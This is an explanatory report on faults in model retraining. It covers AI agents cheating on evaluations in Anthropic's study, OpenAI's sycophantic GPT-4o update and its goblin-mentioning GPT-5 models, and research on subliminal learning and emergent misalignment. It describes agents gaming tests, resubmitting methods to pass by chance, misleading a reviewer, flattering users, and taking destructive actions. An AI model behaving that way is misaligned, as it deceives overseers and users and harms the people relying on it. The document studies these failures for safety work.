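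Chen, Wen and Kirchner therefore kept the held-out data under a separate user account and had Opus 4.8 review the code before each training run and the agents' full records afterwards. Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). No cheating attempt became a winning method. In ten cases, the agent wrote training data that copied the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer.

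In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. An agent could exploit a release gate in the same way if it can retry without limit. If a bad candidate has a 5% chance of passing on each attempt, it has about a 64% chance of passing at least once in 20 independent attempts ($1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$).

The 2.4% includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Such attempts usually show up in Opus's written reasoning, so Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it found most of them, but they might not show up in a future model's reasoning. The rate also comes from a system with hidden tests and code review. A company that gives an agent its test set and asks for a higher score has much less protection against cheating.

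An honest agent can still make mistakes that no test reveals. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that much alignment research involves judgments that are hard to check, so automated work could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. For this reason, Chen, Wen and Kirchner limited their study to failures that existing tests could measure. They inspected about 25 questions and 25 model responses from each test by hand before admitting it.

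## Two faulty OpenAI updates: sycophancy in GPT-4o and goblins in GPT-5

No customers used the student models in Anthropic's experiments, but two faulty updates from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reached hundreds of millions of people. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, flatter users so heavily that OpenAI restored the previous version within days. From November 2025, models in the GPT-5 series mentioned goblins more and more often. OpenAI couldn't fix this by restoring an earlier version, because examples that mentioned goblins had entered the training data for a later model.

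OpenAI's staff choose the changes to training, test each candidate model and decide whether to release it, so its retraining is not an unattended loop. But the two cases involve methods that automated loops also use, such as rewards based on users' reactions and model-written training examples.

### A new reward in GPT-4o

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how OpenAI builds its updates. Engineers fine-tune a model on good answers from people or existing models, then apply reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. They often test small changes to this process separately before combining them in one model.

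In the April update, OpenAI changed how it used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

In the simplest case, the total reward for an answer $y$ is a weighted sum,

$$R(y) = \sum_i w_i\, r_i(y),$$

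where $r_i$ is one signal and $w_i$ is its weight. Suppose a user describes a weak business plan, and the main signal puts an honest answer 0.30 ahead of a flattering one. Three new signals each favor the flattering answer by 0.12. With one or two of them, the honest answer still leads. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.06. These numbers are invented, and some of OpenAI's changes may not have been reward signals at all, but engineers who test changes separately can miss a fault in this way.

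OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and doesn't report an experiment that removes the changes one at a time. In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said only that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

### Good test results and uneasy testers

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, two New York Times reporters, interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). They report that engineers built many versions of the update, and that OpenAI A/B tested the handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety with some users. Users preferred the answers of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it each day.

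OpenAI's offline test results also looked good. The tests covered mathematics, coding, chat and personality, but the release process had no test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, so a model that praised a well-meaning user's bad decision could pass them all.

The A/B test was a poor check for sycophancy because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. Training had favored answers that earned a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and usage. If users like flattery, a flattering model does well on both. OpenAI also used the test to choose among several candidates, which may have favored flattery further. Cursor's test of Composer 1.5 probably overlapped with its reward in a similar way.

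Before each launch, experienced staff talk to the model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some of them reported that this version felt slightly off. OpenAI says that they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy in HH.

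Whichever account is right, the company knew of the testers' doubts and released the model anyway. OpenAI writes that it had to choose between these subjective reports and the positive test results, and that it made "the wrong call". The testers had caught a problem that the automatic tests missed, but they could only advise, and the people who could stop the update gave more weight to the test results.

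### Five days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the GPT-4o update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished on Friday. Users complained almost at once. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In more worrying answers, it validated users' doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

By Sunday, April 27, staff had seen enough complaints and early usage data to act, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday they started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable. The faulty update was in general use for about three days before the rollback began, and some users had it until Tuesday.

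The prompt change was quick but could only partly fix the problem. OpenAI notes in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) that system prompts affect a model's answers less than further training does. Restoring the checkpoint undid all the April update's changes to the weights.

The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the restored version, called GG, dated from late March and was itself sycophantic. OpenAI called it "more balanced", but it was so only in comparison with HH. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates, which included GG. OpenAI could have restored an earlier version, but it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

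This limited how much the rollback could help. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The article doesn't match each case to a model version, so the figure can't be used to measure the harm from HH or GG. The cases still show why a company should also test the version it intends to restore.

During those days, some users presumably gave flattering answers a thumbs-up, which would have entered the logs. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept those ratings out of later training.

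### What became of the promises

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to block launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even when A/B tests looked good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' judgment. It also promised to improve its offline tests, add an "alpha" phase for volunteers in some cases, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

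The sycophancy test arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI reported these scores, on which lower is better:

| Model | Offline sycophancy score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, latest version | 0.145 |
| GPT-5, fast model | 0.052 |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 0.040 |

In early A/B tests, the fast model gave sycophantic answers 69% less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75% less often to paying users. These results are stronger evidence than the offline scores, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. A model can learn to avoid the flattery that such a score detects while keeping subtler kinds, which an offline test built on the same score would miss. The live figures could have the same weakness if OpenAI used the same scoring method to produce them.

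For an update in October 2025, OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts and added evaluation sets to its tests, including one for emotional reliance on the model. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November, did slightly worse than the October version on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance. A decline this small doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise, since a sensible rule would allow for noise, but the new tests did not prevent every measured decline.

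By September 2026, sycophancy no longer had its own heading in the alignment chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). OpenAI may test it elsewhere, for instance in its mental health benchmark, which uses simulated users. These scores don't show whether OpenAI has kept the promise that would have mattered most in April 2025, to let testers' doubts alone stop a launch. The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the head of ChatGPT pointed employees to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

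OpenAI had also promised to let users choose among several default personalities. It did, and one of those personalities, called "Nerdy", turned out to be the source of the goblins.

### From a Nerdy style to goblins everywhere

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring although the context gives little reason for it. A researcher can identify one by comparing how often a word appears in a model's answers with how often it appears in other texts of the same kind.

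OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT mentioned goblins in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was too familiar, so staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to check for both words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and the use of "gremlin" by 52%. The post doesn't give the starting rates, which were presumably low. OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

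GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase and a second investigation. The Nerdy system prompt told the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor. This style accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all its mentions of "goblin". The rate of mentions per response was therefore much higher with the style than without it:

$$\frac{0.667 / 0.025}{0.333 / 0.975} \approx 78.$$

Staff then used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to look for a cause in the training records. Codex compared answers to the same task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" and examined their rewards. The reward for the Nerdy style stood out. For each dataset $d$, a natural way to measure its preference is

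$$u_d = \bar R_d(\text{with a creature word}) - \bar R_d(\text{without}),$$

where $\bar R_d$ is the average reward. The difference was positive in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited.

The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which answers with a goblin earned a higher reward, not the share of goblin answers that did or the amount by which the reward rose. A dataset with a tiny difference counts as much as one with a large difference, and OpenAI gives neither the sizes of the differences nor the number of datasets. The figure could mean 16 of 21 datasets or 160 of 210. The comparison also can't isolate the effect of the word, because an answer with a goblin may be more playful in other ways. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with a plain word and scoring the answer again.

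The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet the habit spread to responses without it. As training went on, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If they quadrupled in both settings, for example, they might go from 1 in 100 to 4 in 100 responses with the prompt and from 1 in 8,000 to 4 in 8,000 without it. The second increase is much smaller in absolute terms but applies to nearly all of ChatGPT's traffic.

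After that, the habit could pass from one model to the next through the training data. OpenAI saves some of the answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning and uses them to fine-tune later models, which in effect creates a feedback loop. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin". It also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, as well as frogs, though most mentions of frogs were justified.

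OpenAI doesn't say how many such examples there were, and it didn't train a model without them for comparison. The examples could explain why the habit lasted, but it is unknown how much they contributed.

### Experiments on how the habit spreads

The goblins led Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run a controlled experiment on smaller models, described in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned the models on examples that all began with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" and had answers containing the word "Goblin". They then tested the models with that prompt and with others.

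Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of its answers under the training prompt and 39.4% under the other prompts. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 60.1% and 50.5%. A habit that engineers teach a model in one setting can therefore spread to most others, at least when the training prompt is this ordinary.

Behaviors trained under more unusual prompts spread less to other prompts. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each training prompt moved a model's internal activations from their usual state, across 120 fine-tuned models, four behaviors and 15 training prompts. The further a prompt moved the activations, the less the new behavior spread, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B. In one test with a playful mentor prompt similar to Nerdy, the goblin rate was 61.9 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

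This doesn't necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding that the habit spread beyond Nerdy, because the two measures differ. Zhao and colleagues subtracted one rate from the other, while OpenAI compared relative growth. A habit can grow at the same pace in both settings and still be far more common in one. The training also differed, since Zhao and colleagues taught the word directly and OpenAI's model learned it from a reward.

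Earlier training also affected how far a new habit spread. Zhao and colleagues first taught a model the goblin habit without a system prompt, then taught it sycophancy under a different prompt. The gap in sycophancy between the training prompt and other prompts was 7.4 points, compared with 20.7 points without the goblin stage. Large commercial models go through many stages of training, so testing the last stage alone may underestimate how far a new habit will spread.

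Zhao and colleagues greatly reduced the spread by mixing in replay data, which consisted of answers that the original model had written without a system prompt. Qwen3-4B then mentioned goblins in 4.0% of its answers under other prompts, down from 39.4%, while its rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 62.7%. This works because the original model had no goblin habit. If engineers had replayed answers from GPT-5.4 when they trained GPT-5.5, they might have preserved the habit they wanted to contain.

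### Why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy style in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 dropped. Based on the earlier figures, they would have fallen by about two-thirds if the model mentioned goblins to former Nerdy users as rarely as to everyone else. The other third came from ordinary conversations, which the change did not affect.

GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy option in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did when Nerdy was not selected. Its training had begun before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data already contained the words. Retiring the style removed an option from ChatGPT but did not change that data. Some users who ran GPT-5.5 through OpenClaw, an outside agent tool, found it kept calling software bugs "gremlins" and "goblins", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem*.

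OpenAI took four measures, each of which reached a different part of the problem.

| Measure | What it changed | What it left in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retiring the Nerdy style | Answers to users who had chosen it | The habit in other answers |
| Removing the reward for creature words | Later training | Existing weights and saved examples |
| Filtering creature words from training data | Models trained on the filtered data | GPT-5.5, whose training had already begun |
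| Adding an instruction to Codex | GPT-5.5's answers in Codex | GPT-5.5's weights |

The instruction told GPT-5.5 not to mention "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. OpenAI also published a command that deletes it for users who want the goblins back, which implies that the habit was still in the weights. OpenAI's post doesn't include how often a model trained on the filtered data mentions these creatures, so it doesn't show how well the filter worked.

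### Restoring a checkpoint and withdrawing data

When OpenAI restored GG, it had a saved model that the April update had not changed. It had no similar checkpoint that would solve the goblin problem. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.1 both had the goblin habit, which may have begun even before GPT-5.1. Users would also have lost several generations of improvements if OpenAI had returned to an older model, and training a new model on the same saved answers could have brought the goblins back.

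A small amount of notation makes the difference clearer. Suppose a company trains each version $M_k$ from the same clean base model $M_0$ on a dataset $D_k$, and then adds some of the new model's answers, $G(M_k)$, to the next dataset:

$$M_k = \text{Train}(M_0, D_k), \qquad D_{k+1} = D_k \cup G(M_k).$$

If $M_3$ is faulty, the company can restore $M_2$ immediately. But $G(M_3)$ is still in $D_4$, so $M_4$ may learn the fault even though its training starts from the clean base. The company therefore has to withdraw $G(M_3)$ too. If it discovers the fault only after releasing $M_5$, it also has to examine the answers that $M_4$ and $M_5$ contributed, since both models may have learned it.

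This is possible only if the company has recorded which model wrote each example. The bank's engineers, for instance, would need to know which refund messages a faulty teacher had written and which students had trained on them. Otherwise they would have to search for the fault itself. OpenAI could search for the goblins because the examples contained recognizable words.

A word filter can remove a sensible answer about folklore and keep an answer that has the same forced playfulness but mentions no creature. Withdrawing everything the faulty model wrote is safer because it removes those playful answers too, but it also discards many good examples. Full withdrawal would matter most for traits that can pass through training data without any visible sign.

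Withdrawing the data isn't enough if the process that produced it continues. OpenAI therefore removed the reward for creature words, since the next round of reinforcement learning could otherwise have produced more of the same data. The April fault needed a similar fix, because another update with the same mix of rewards might have made the model just as sycophantic.

### Counting words and judging answers

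Software can easily count the word "goblin" in millions of answers. OpenAI first did so in November but didn't retire the Nerdy style until March, about four months later. Staff couldn't tell from the count alone whether the change mattered or where it came from.

A change of judgment is harder to find because there is no particular word to search for. "That plan has potential" may be flattery or a fair opinion, depending on the plan, so someone has to assess the plan before judging the answer. OpenAI's offline tests included many answers from HH, but none compared the model's opinion with a separate assessment of what it was judging.

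The bank would face the same difficulty. If a teacher put goblins into its refund messages, an engineer could find them with a text search. But if it began to miscategorize borderline messages and the student's error rate rose from 4% to 6%, every message would still look normal. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise at the 5% significance level, the bank would need correct labels for roughly 1,900 randomly chosen messages from each version of the student.

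## Experiments on what a student learns besides its task

OpenAI could search its training data for goblins because the word appeared there. A student can also pick up unwanted behavior from data that contains nothing to search for. In some experiments, researchers trained a student on examples with no apparent connection to the behavior it later showed. In others, the examples contained a fault in one narrow subject, and the student's behavior changed far outside that subject. Even harmless examples can make a student less cautious. An operator can therefore learn only a limited amount by reading or filtering the data before an update.

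### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student can pick up a teacher's trait from data that seems unrelated to it. *Nature* published their study in April 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) explains the study's design and repeats part of it on models that anyone can download.

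Researchers give a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls, through fine-tuning or a system prompt. The teacher then does unrelated work, such as writing code or continuing lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a typical request, in which the teacher sees 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and has to add up to ten more values. A filter removes answers that refer to the trait and, in the number task, anything except correctly formatted numbers. The student starts from the same base model as the teacher and trains on the remaining answers, without the system prompt. When researchers later ask the student for its favorite animal, it often names the teacher's.

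Any fine-tuning on numbers might shift a model's answers about animals, so the researchers train a second student in the same way on numbers from a teacher without the trait and measure the difference between the two students.

Students can pick up harmful traits as well as harmless ones like a favorite animal. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, students gave harmful answers after training on numbers from a misaligned teacher, meaning one whose behavior conflicts with its developers' intentions. They did so even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

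In their reproduction, van der Weijden and colleagues trained LoRA adapters on 10,000 filtered answers from each teacher. They confirmed the original finding with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. In their most striking example, a student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, versus 0.06% for the control student.

The effect varied by animal, model and type of data. Three of the Qwen students became less likely to name their teacher's preferred animal (elephant, dog or tiger). Gemma3-4B showed a smaller effect overall than Qwen, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. Chess moves also transmitted preferences, though generally more weakly than numbers did. One-digit numbers carried more of the signal than three-digit numbers, the opposite of what Van der Weijden and colleagues expected.

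Some students also became worse at following instructions. The Qwen students trained on numbers from animal-loving teachers gave a valid one-word answer only about half the time, down from 99%. Testing whether the students still answered in the requested format would have revealed a problem, but not its cause.

### Why a shared starting point matters

A short calculation shows why imitation on one subject can affect another. Suppose the teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and the teacher's trait comes from a small change $\Delta$ to its weights. Let $z(\theta)$ be a model's outputs on the training requests, and let $J$, the Jacobian, record how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small $\Delta$,

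$$z(\theta_0+\Delta)-z(\theta_0)\approx J\Delta.$$

The student tries to match the teacher's outputs. If its own weights have changed by $\delta$ and it minimizes half the squared difference between the outputs, its loss is

$$L(\delta)\approx \tfrac12\,\lVert J\delta-J\Delta\rVert^2.$$

At the start, $\delta=0$ and the gradient of this loss is $-J^\top J\Delta$. One small training step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the student's weights by

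$$\delta_1=\eta\,J^\top J\Delta.$$

The product of this step with the teacher's change shows whether the two point in a similar direction:

$$\Delta^\top\delta_1=\eta\,\Delta^\top J^\top J\Delta=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0.$$

The student's first training step never points away from the teacher, whatever the training requests are about, because a squared length is never negative. Training the student to imitate the numbers changes weights that also help determine what it writes about owls.

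The student's step doesn't necessarily transfer the teacher's trait. For example, if a model has two weights and its outputs depend only on the first, then $J=(1\;\;0)$. If the teacher's change is $\Delta=(3,4)$, the student's step is $\eta(3,0)$, which copies part of the first change and none of the second. If the strength of the trait were the second weight minus the first, the teacher's change would raise it by 1, while the student's step would lower it by $3\eta$. This might be one reason some students in the reproduction ended up with a weaker preference for their teacher's animal.

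To guarantee that the trait doesn't weaken, the calculation needs a further assumption: the teacher acquired the trait in one small gradient step on a loss $L_{\text{trait}}$ that measures it. Then $\Delta=-\epsilon\nabla L_{\text{trait}}(\theta_0)$, and the student's step changes that loss by approximately

$$\nabla L_{\text{trait}}^\top\delta_1=-\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\le 0.$$

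In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result by following the student's predictions instead of its weights, also for a teacher that has taken one step. The argument assumes that both models start from identical weights and take a single step, and that the changes are small enough for the linear approximation. If the outputs reflect none of the teacher's change, so that $J\Delta$ is zero, nothing passes to the student. Zhang and Chen (2026) point out in *Quantum Subliminal Learning* that the result doesn't guarantee that later steps stay aligned with the teacher. In their experiments, a teacher that had moved very far from the starting point passed on less.

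The calculation also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes only from a system prompt, because its weights haven't changed and $\Delta$ is zero. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, suggest a way to extend it to this case. In two open models, they found that adding a single vector to the model's internal activations closely approximates the effect of the teacher's prompt and accounts for the transfer. Adding a fixed vector is equivalent to changing some constant terms in the network, so a prompt may act much like a small change in weights.

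In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) tested longer training with a small network that had ten outputs for recognizing handwritten digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognize digits. The student was trained only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on random noise, yet it then recognized 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% by chance.

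At 78% of the training steps, the gradient for imitation pointed slightly in the same direction as the gradient for recognizing digits. The average cosine between them was only 0.0075, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part at each step, the student recognized only 10% of digits correctly but imitated the teacher just as well. A small bias had therefore added up over many steps, and it could not have been detected from the imitation loss alone.

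A teacher's ordinary outputs may reveal less of a change in the teacher than outputs added for an experiment. Zhang and Chen trained networks to recognize both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher networks to confuse trousers with sandals. The student networks copied only the teachers' scores for digits. A student with a narrow network showed the confusion at about 41% of its teacher's rate, while students with convolutional networks, a type often used for images, showed almost none. A student that learns only the category of each bank message may likewise pick up less from its teacher than one that copies long texts, but results from small image networks are weak evidence about language models.

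### Adapters, larger datasets and different base models

Several choices that make retraining cheaper or more reliable can strengthen subliminal learning. Feng and colleagues trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favored cats. A student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time when all its weights were trained, and 87% of the time when it was trained with a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible.

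Feng and colleagues had expected restrictions on the student's weights to limit the transfer. They suggest that the restrictions instead favor simple solutions. A general preference for cats may be a simpler change than memorizing thousands of sequences, so a student with little room to memorize learns the preference. More varied data also increased the transfer. With 500,000 sequences, even the students with no adapter acquired the preference strongly, whereas repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times worked much less well.

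For each type of student, Feng and colleagues reported results at the training speed that produced the strongest transfer, provided that the student still wrote coherent text. A typical run may therefore produce less than 87%. Their results still mean that an operator can't call a dataset safe without considering how the student will train on it.

Transfer depends even more on the base model. Nature Asia reports that Cloud and colleagues saw transfer mainly when the teacher and student were the same model, such as GPT-4.1, and that they consider the traits they studied simplistic. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, found substantially weaker transfer between different models, and Feng and colleagues also found it to be weak. Even a shared base model isn't always enough. In *Subliminal Steering* (2026), prompting the teacher produced meaningful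 transfer in only one of four models.

In many fleets, the teacher and student have different base models, as Pioneer's Claude agent and its students do. NVIDIA's teacher and students both come from the Llama family, but models of different sizes can't have identical weights. Composer 2.5 is much closer to the experiments, because its teacher is the same model with a hint. Cursor wants the student to learn the hint, but the calculation above gives no reason to expect that only the intended part will transfer. Most of the repair methods in Anthropic's study also trained students on their own answers. An operator can reduce the risk of unintended transfer by choosing a teacher from another family, at least for simple traits.

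### What a reader could find in the numbers

The training data in these experiments were lists of numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish the numbers of a panda-loving teacher from those of an ordinary one. It scored 0.53, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that wrote the numbers can't match them to a trait better than chance. In the same article, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had left some meaningful references in the data.

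Her doubt seems more plausible for ordinary prose than for three-digit numbers. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that some planted traits survive filtering of the training data, and calls for auditing the trained model as well. However, Feng and colleagues note that in follow-up work, people and language models could often identify subtle traces in that data by reading it.

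Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for why reading examples one at a time reveals so little. They measure how much more likely an answer $r$ to a request $p$ is under the biased system prompt than under a neutral one. With a single neutral prompt, this "preference gap" is

$$G(p,r)=\log P(r\mid s_{\text{biased}},p)-\log P(r\mid s_{\text{neutral}},p).$$

The average gap over answers that the biased teacher writes is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, so it is never negative, but the gap for a single answer can be positive or negative. A single example's gap correlated only weakly with its immediate effect on the student (0.05 to 0.27). Liu and colleagues also sorted the examples into ten groups and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average gap and the student's change was higher, between 0.77 and 0.85.

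No reader will notice that an answer is only 1% more likely under one prompt than another, but software can add up such differences over 10,000 answers. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) uses this idea in SALVE, a tool that searches for the system prompt that makes the whole dataset most likely. In 18 of 20 runs on number sequences from Qwen teachers, SALVE found a prompt that named the right animal. A reviewer could read such a prompt in a few seconds. One began by describing an assistant with "a profound love for cats".

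SALVE also recovered traits from datasets that had not changed the student. Hu and colleagues then made the missing traits transfer in some models by changing how the student was trained. So a model that resists subliminal learning under one setup, as Ministral did, may not resist it under another.

The tool works less reliably when researchers put the trait into the teacher's activations instead of its prompt. It also needs access to a model's weights, so a customer paying for Claude's answers couldn't run it on Claude. Running it on a different model would be a harder test, because that model might not associate the same numbers with the trait.

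An operator who knows before training which trait to look for can also limit it during training. Liu and colleagues penalized the student for moving too far in the direction associated with a trait. For students trained on numbers written by a misaligned teacher, the penalty cut the share of malicious answers from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the number task.

### Unsafe habits in agent distillation

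Number sequences are unlike the data companies train students on. Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied a more realistic case in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, first published in April 2026. They later reported smaller effects from a larger test.

In one experiment, researchers trained a teacher model, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right response. The teacher then wrote 400 plans for safe tasks, such as reading files and preparing reports. A filter discarded any plan that named a destructive tool or contained words such as "delete", "wipe" or "purge". The student, which started from the same base model, trained on the plans that remained.

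Dang and colleagues tested the student on 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete something or choose a reversible action such as archiving it. They compared it with the original model and two control students. One control learned from a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other from a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with every deletion replaced by a reversible action. In a second test, the models could investigate before acting, and software carried out their actions in a simulated environment.

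| Model | Destructive first action, one-step test | Destructive first action, multi-step test | Multi-step runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the harmless teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the destructive teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

Fine-tuning itself caused some of the increase in the one-step test, since the students of both control teachers also became more destructive. In the multi-step test, which separates the trait from this effect more clearly, the destructive teacher's student started with a destructive action 20 percentage points more often than the reversible-action teacher's student.

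Results varied greatly between training runs. In the one-step test, the three students of the destructive teacher chose a destructive action first in 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8% of trials. A company that trained only the second student might conclude that the problem was minor.

When three Qwen2.5-7B students learned from the Llama teacher, their rate averaged 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. But one of the three scored only 3.6%, so this is weak evidence of transfer between model families. With the 8-billion and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama as teacher and student, the rate rose by 13 to 15 percentage points, whichever was the teacher. Teachers and students from the same family may therefore pose some risk even if their weights differ, as they do in NVIDIA's blueprint.

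The surviving plans gave a reader little reason to worry. One, for example, told the agent to record the results of a load test with its reporting tool. Dang and colleagues also asked another language model to flag any plan that hinted at destruction. This check removed one of 1,200 plans, and students trained on the rest were no safer. The surviving plans were about 9 to 14 words long, compared with roughly 65 for the original model's plans. A reader might have noticed the short length, but the control teachers wrote plans in the same form, and their students stayed close to the original model in the multi-step test.

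The discarded plans revealed far more than the cleaned data. For a task about recording the outcome of an incident review, the teacher had proposed deleting the review file. Across the three runs, the filter removed 84%, 39% and 68% of the destructive teacher's plans, but no more than three of the 400 from either control teacher. Operators would miss this warning if they looked only at the cleaned data. Checking how much the filter removed would give them reason to stop the update and examine the teacher.

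Filtering might help pass on the trait. It left no examples for some of the safe tasks, so the choice of surviving tasks could contain information about the teacher. Students tended to be more destructive when fewer plans survived, but that could be due to chance or a more destructive teacher. Transfer also occurred in larger models when most of the plans survived, so heavy filtering isn't necessary.

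Dang and colleagues trained their teacher to have a strong habit of deleting things, which a commercial teacher is unlikely to have. The experiment's other details, including LoRA adapters, keyword filters and task plans, are closer to those of a fleet. The student also kept its general abilities. It scored 65.7% on a test of broad knowledge, compared with 68.4% for the original model, and slightly higher than the original on school mathematics. A release gate based on those scores would probably let the student through, so Dang and colleagues recommend testing both teachers and students on ambiguous tasks.

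### Emergent misalignment

In subliminal learning, the student acquires a trait that its teacher already has. Emergent misalignment occurs when a student trained on examples of a narrow fault also starts to misbehave in other situations. Betley, Warncke and colleagues reported emergent misalignment in 2025, in a study *Nature* published in 2026. According to Feng and colleagues' summary, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code became broadly misaligned.

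The fault in this case is in the text, where a programmer who knows about security could find it, although someone who checked only whether the programs ran might miss it. Even the security expert would probably expect the student to write insecure programs, not to behave badly in conversations about other subjects. Reading the data can therefore reveal the fault without showing how far its effects will spread, and a test of coding ability wouldn't show that either.

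Feng and colleagues also describe research by Soligo, Turner and colleagues, who kept the bad behavior narrow by penalizing the student for moving away from the original model. A natural form of such a penalty is

$$L=L_{\text{text}}+\beta\,D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_0(\cdot\mid x')\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x')\big),$$

where $x'$ is a request outside the narrow task, $\pi_0$ is the original model, $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the original model gives a safe answer with a probability of 0.99 and a harmful one with a probability of 0.01. If the student changes these to 0.80 and 0.20, the divergence rises from zero to about 0.18. The student can still learn the insecure code, but it pays a price for changing its other answers.

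This remedy can make subliminal learning worse. In Feng and colleagues' experiments, several restrictions that kept a student close to its starting point made hidden preferences transfer more strongly.

A defense can also fail later in training. Liu and colleagues mention a method that suppressed emergent misalignment in short runs by constraining some of the model's internal features. The bad behavior later returned, apparently through other internal pathways. A company that tests a defense only in short runs could overestimate how well it works.

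Because the fault is in the examples themselves, there is no obvious reason the teacher and student must share a base model. The experiment therefore applies to more fleets than subliminal learning does, but only if their training data has a similar fault. A refund message in the wrong category is an ordinary mistake and probably much less likely to change a model's general behavior than deliberately insecure code. Coding assistants such as Cursor's Composer, whose live training could reward insecure edits, are a closer match, though Cursor has not reported any emergent misalignment.

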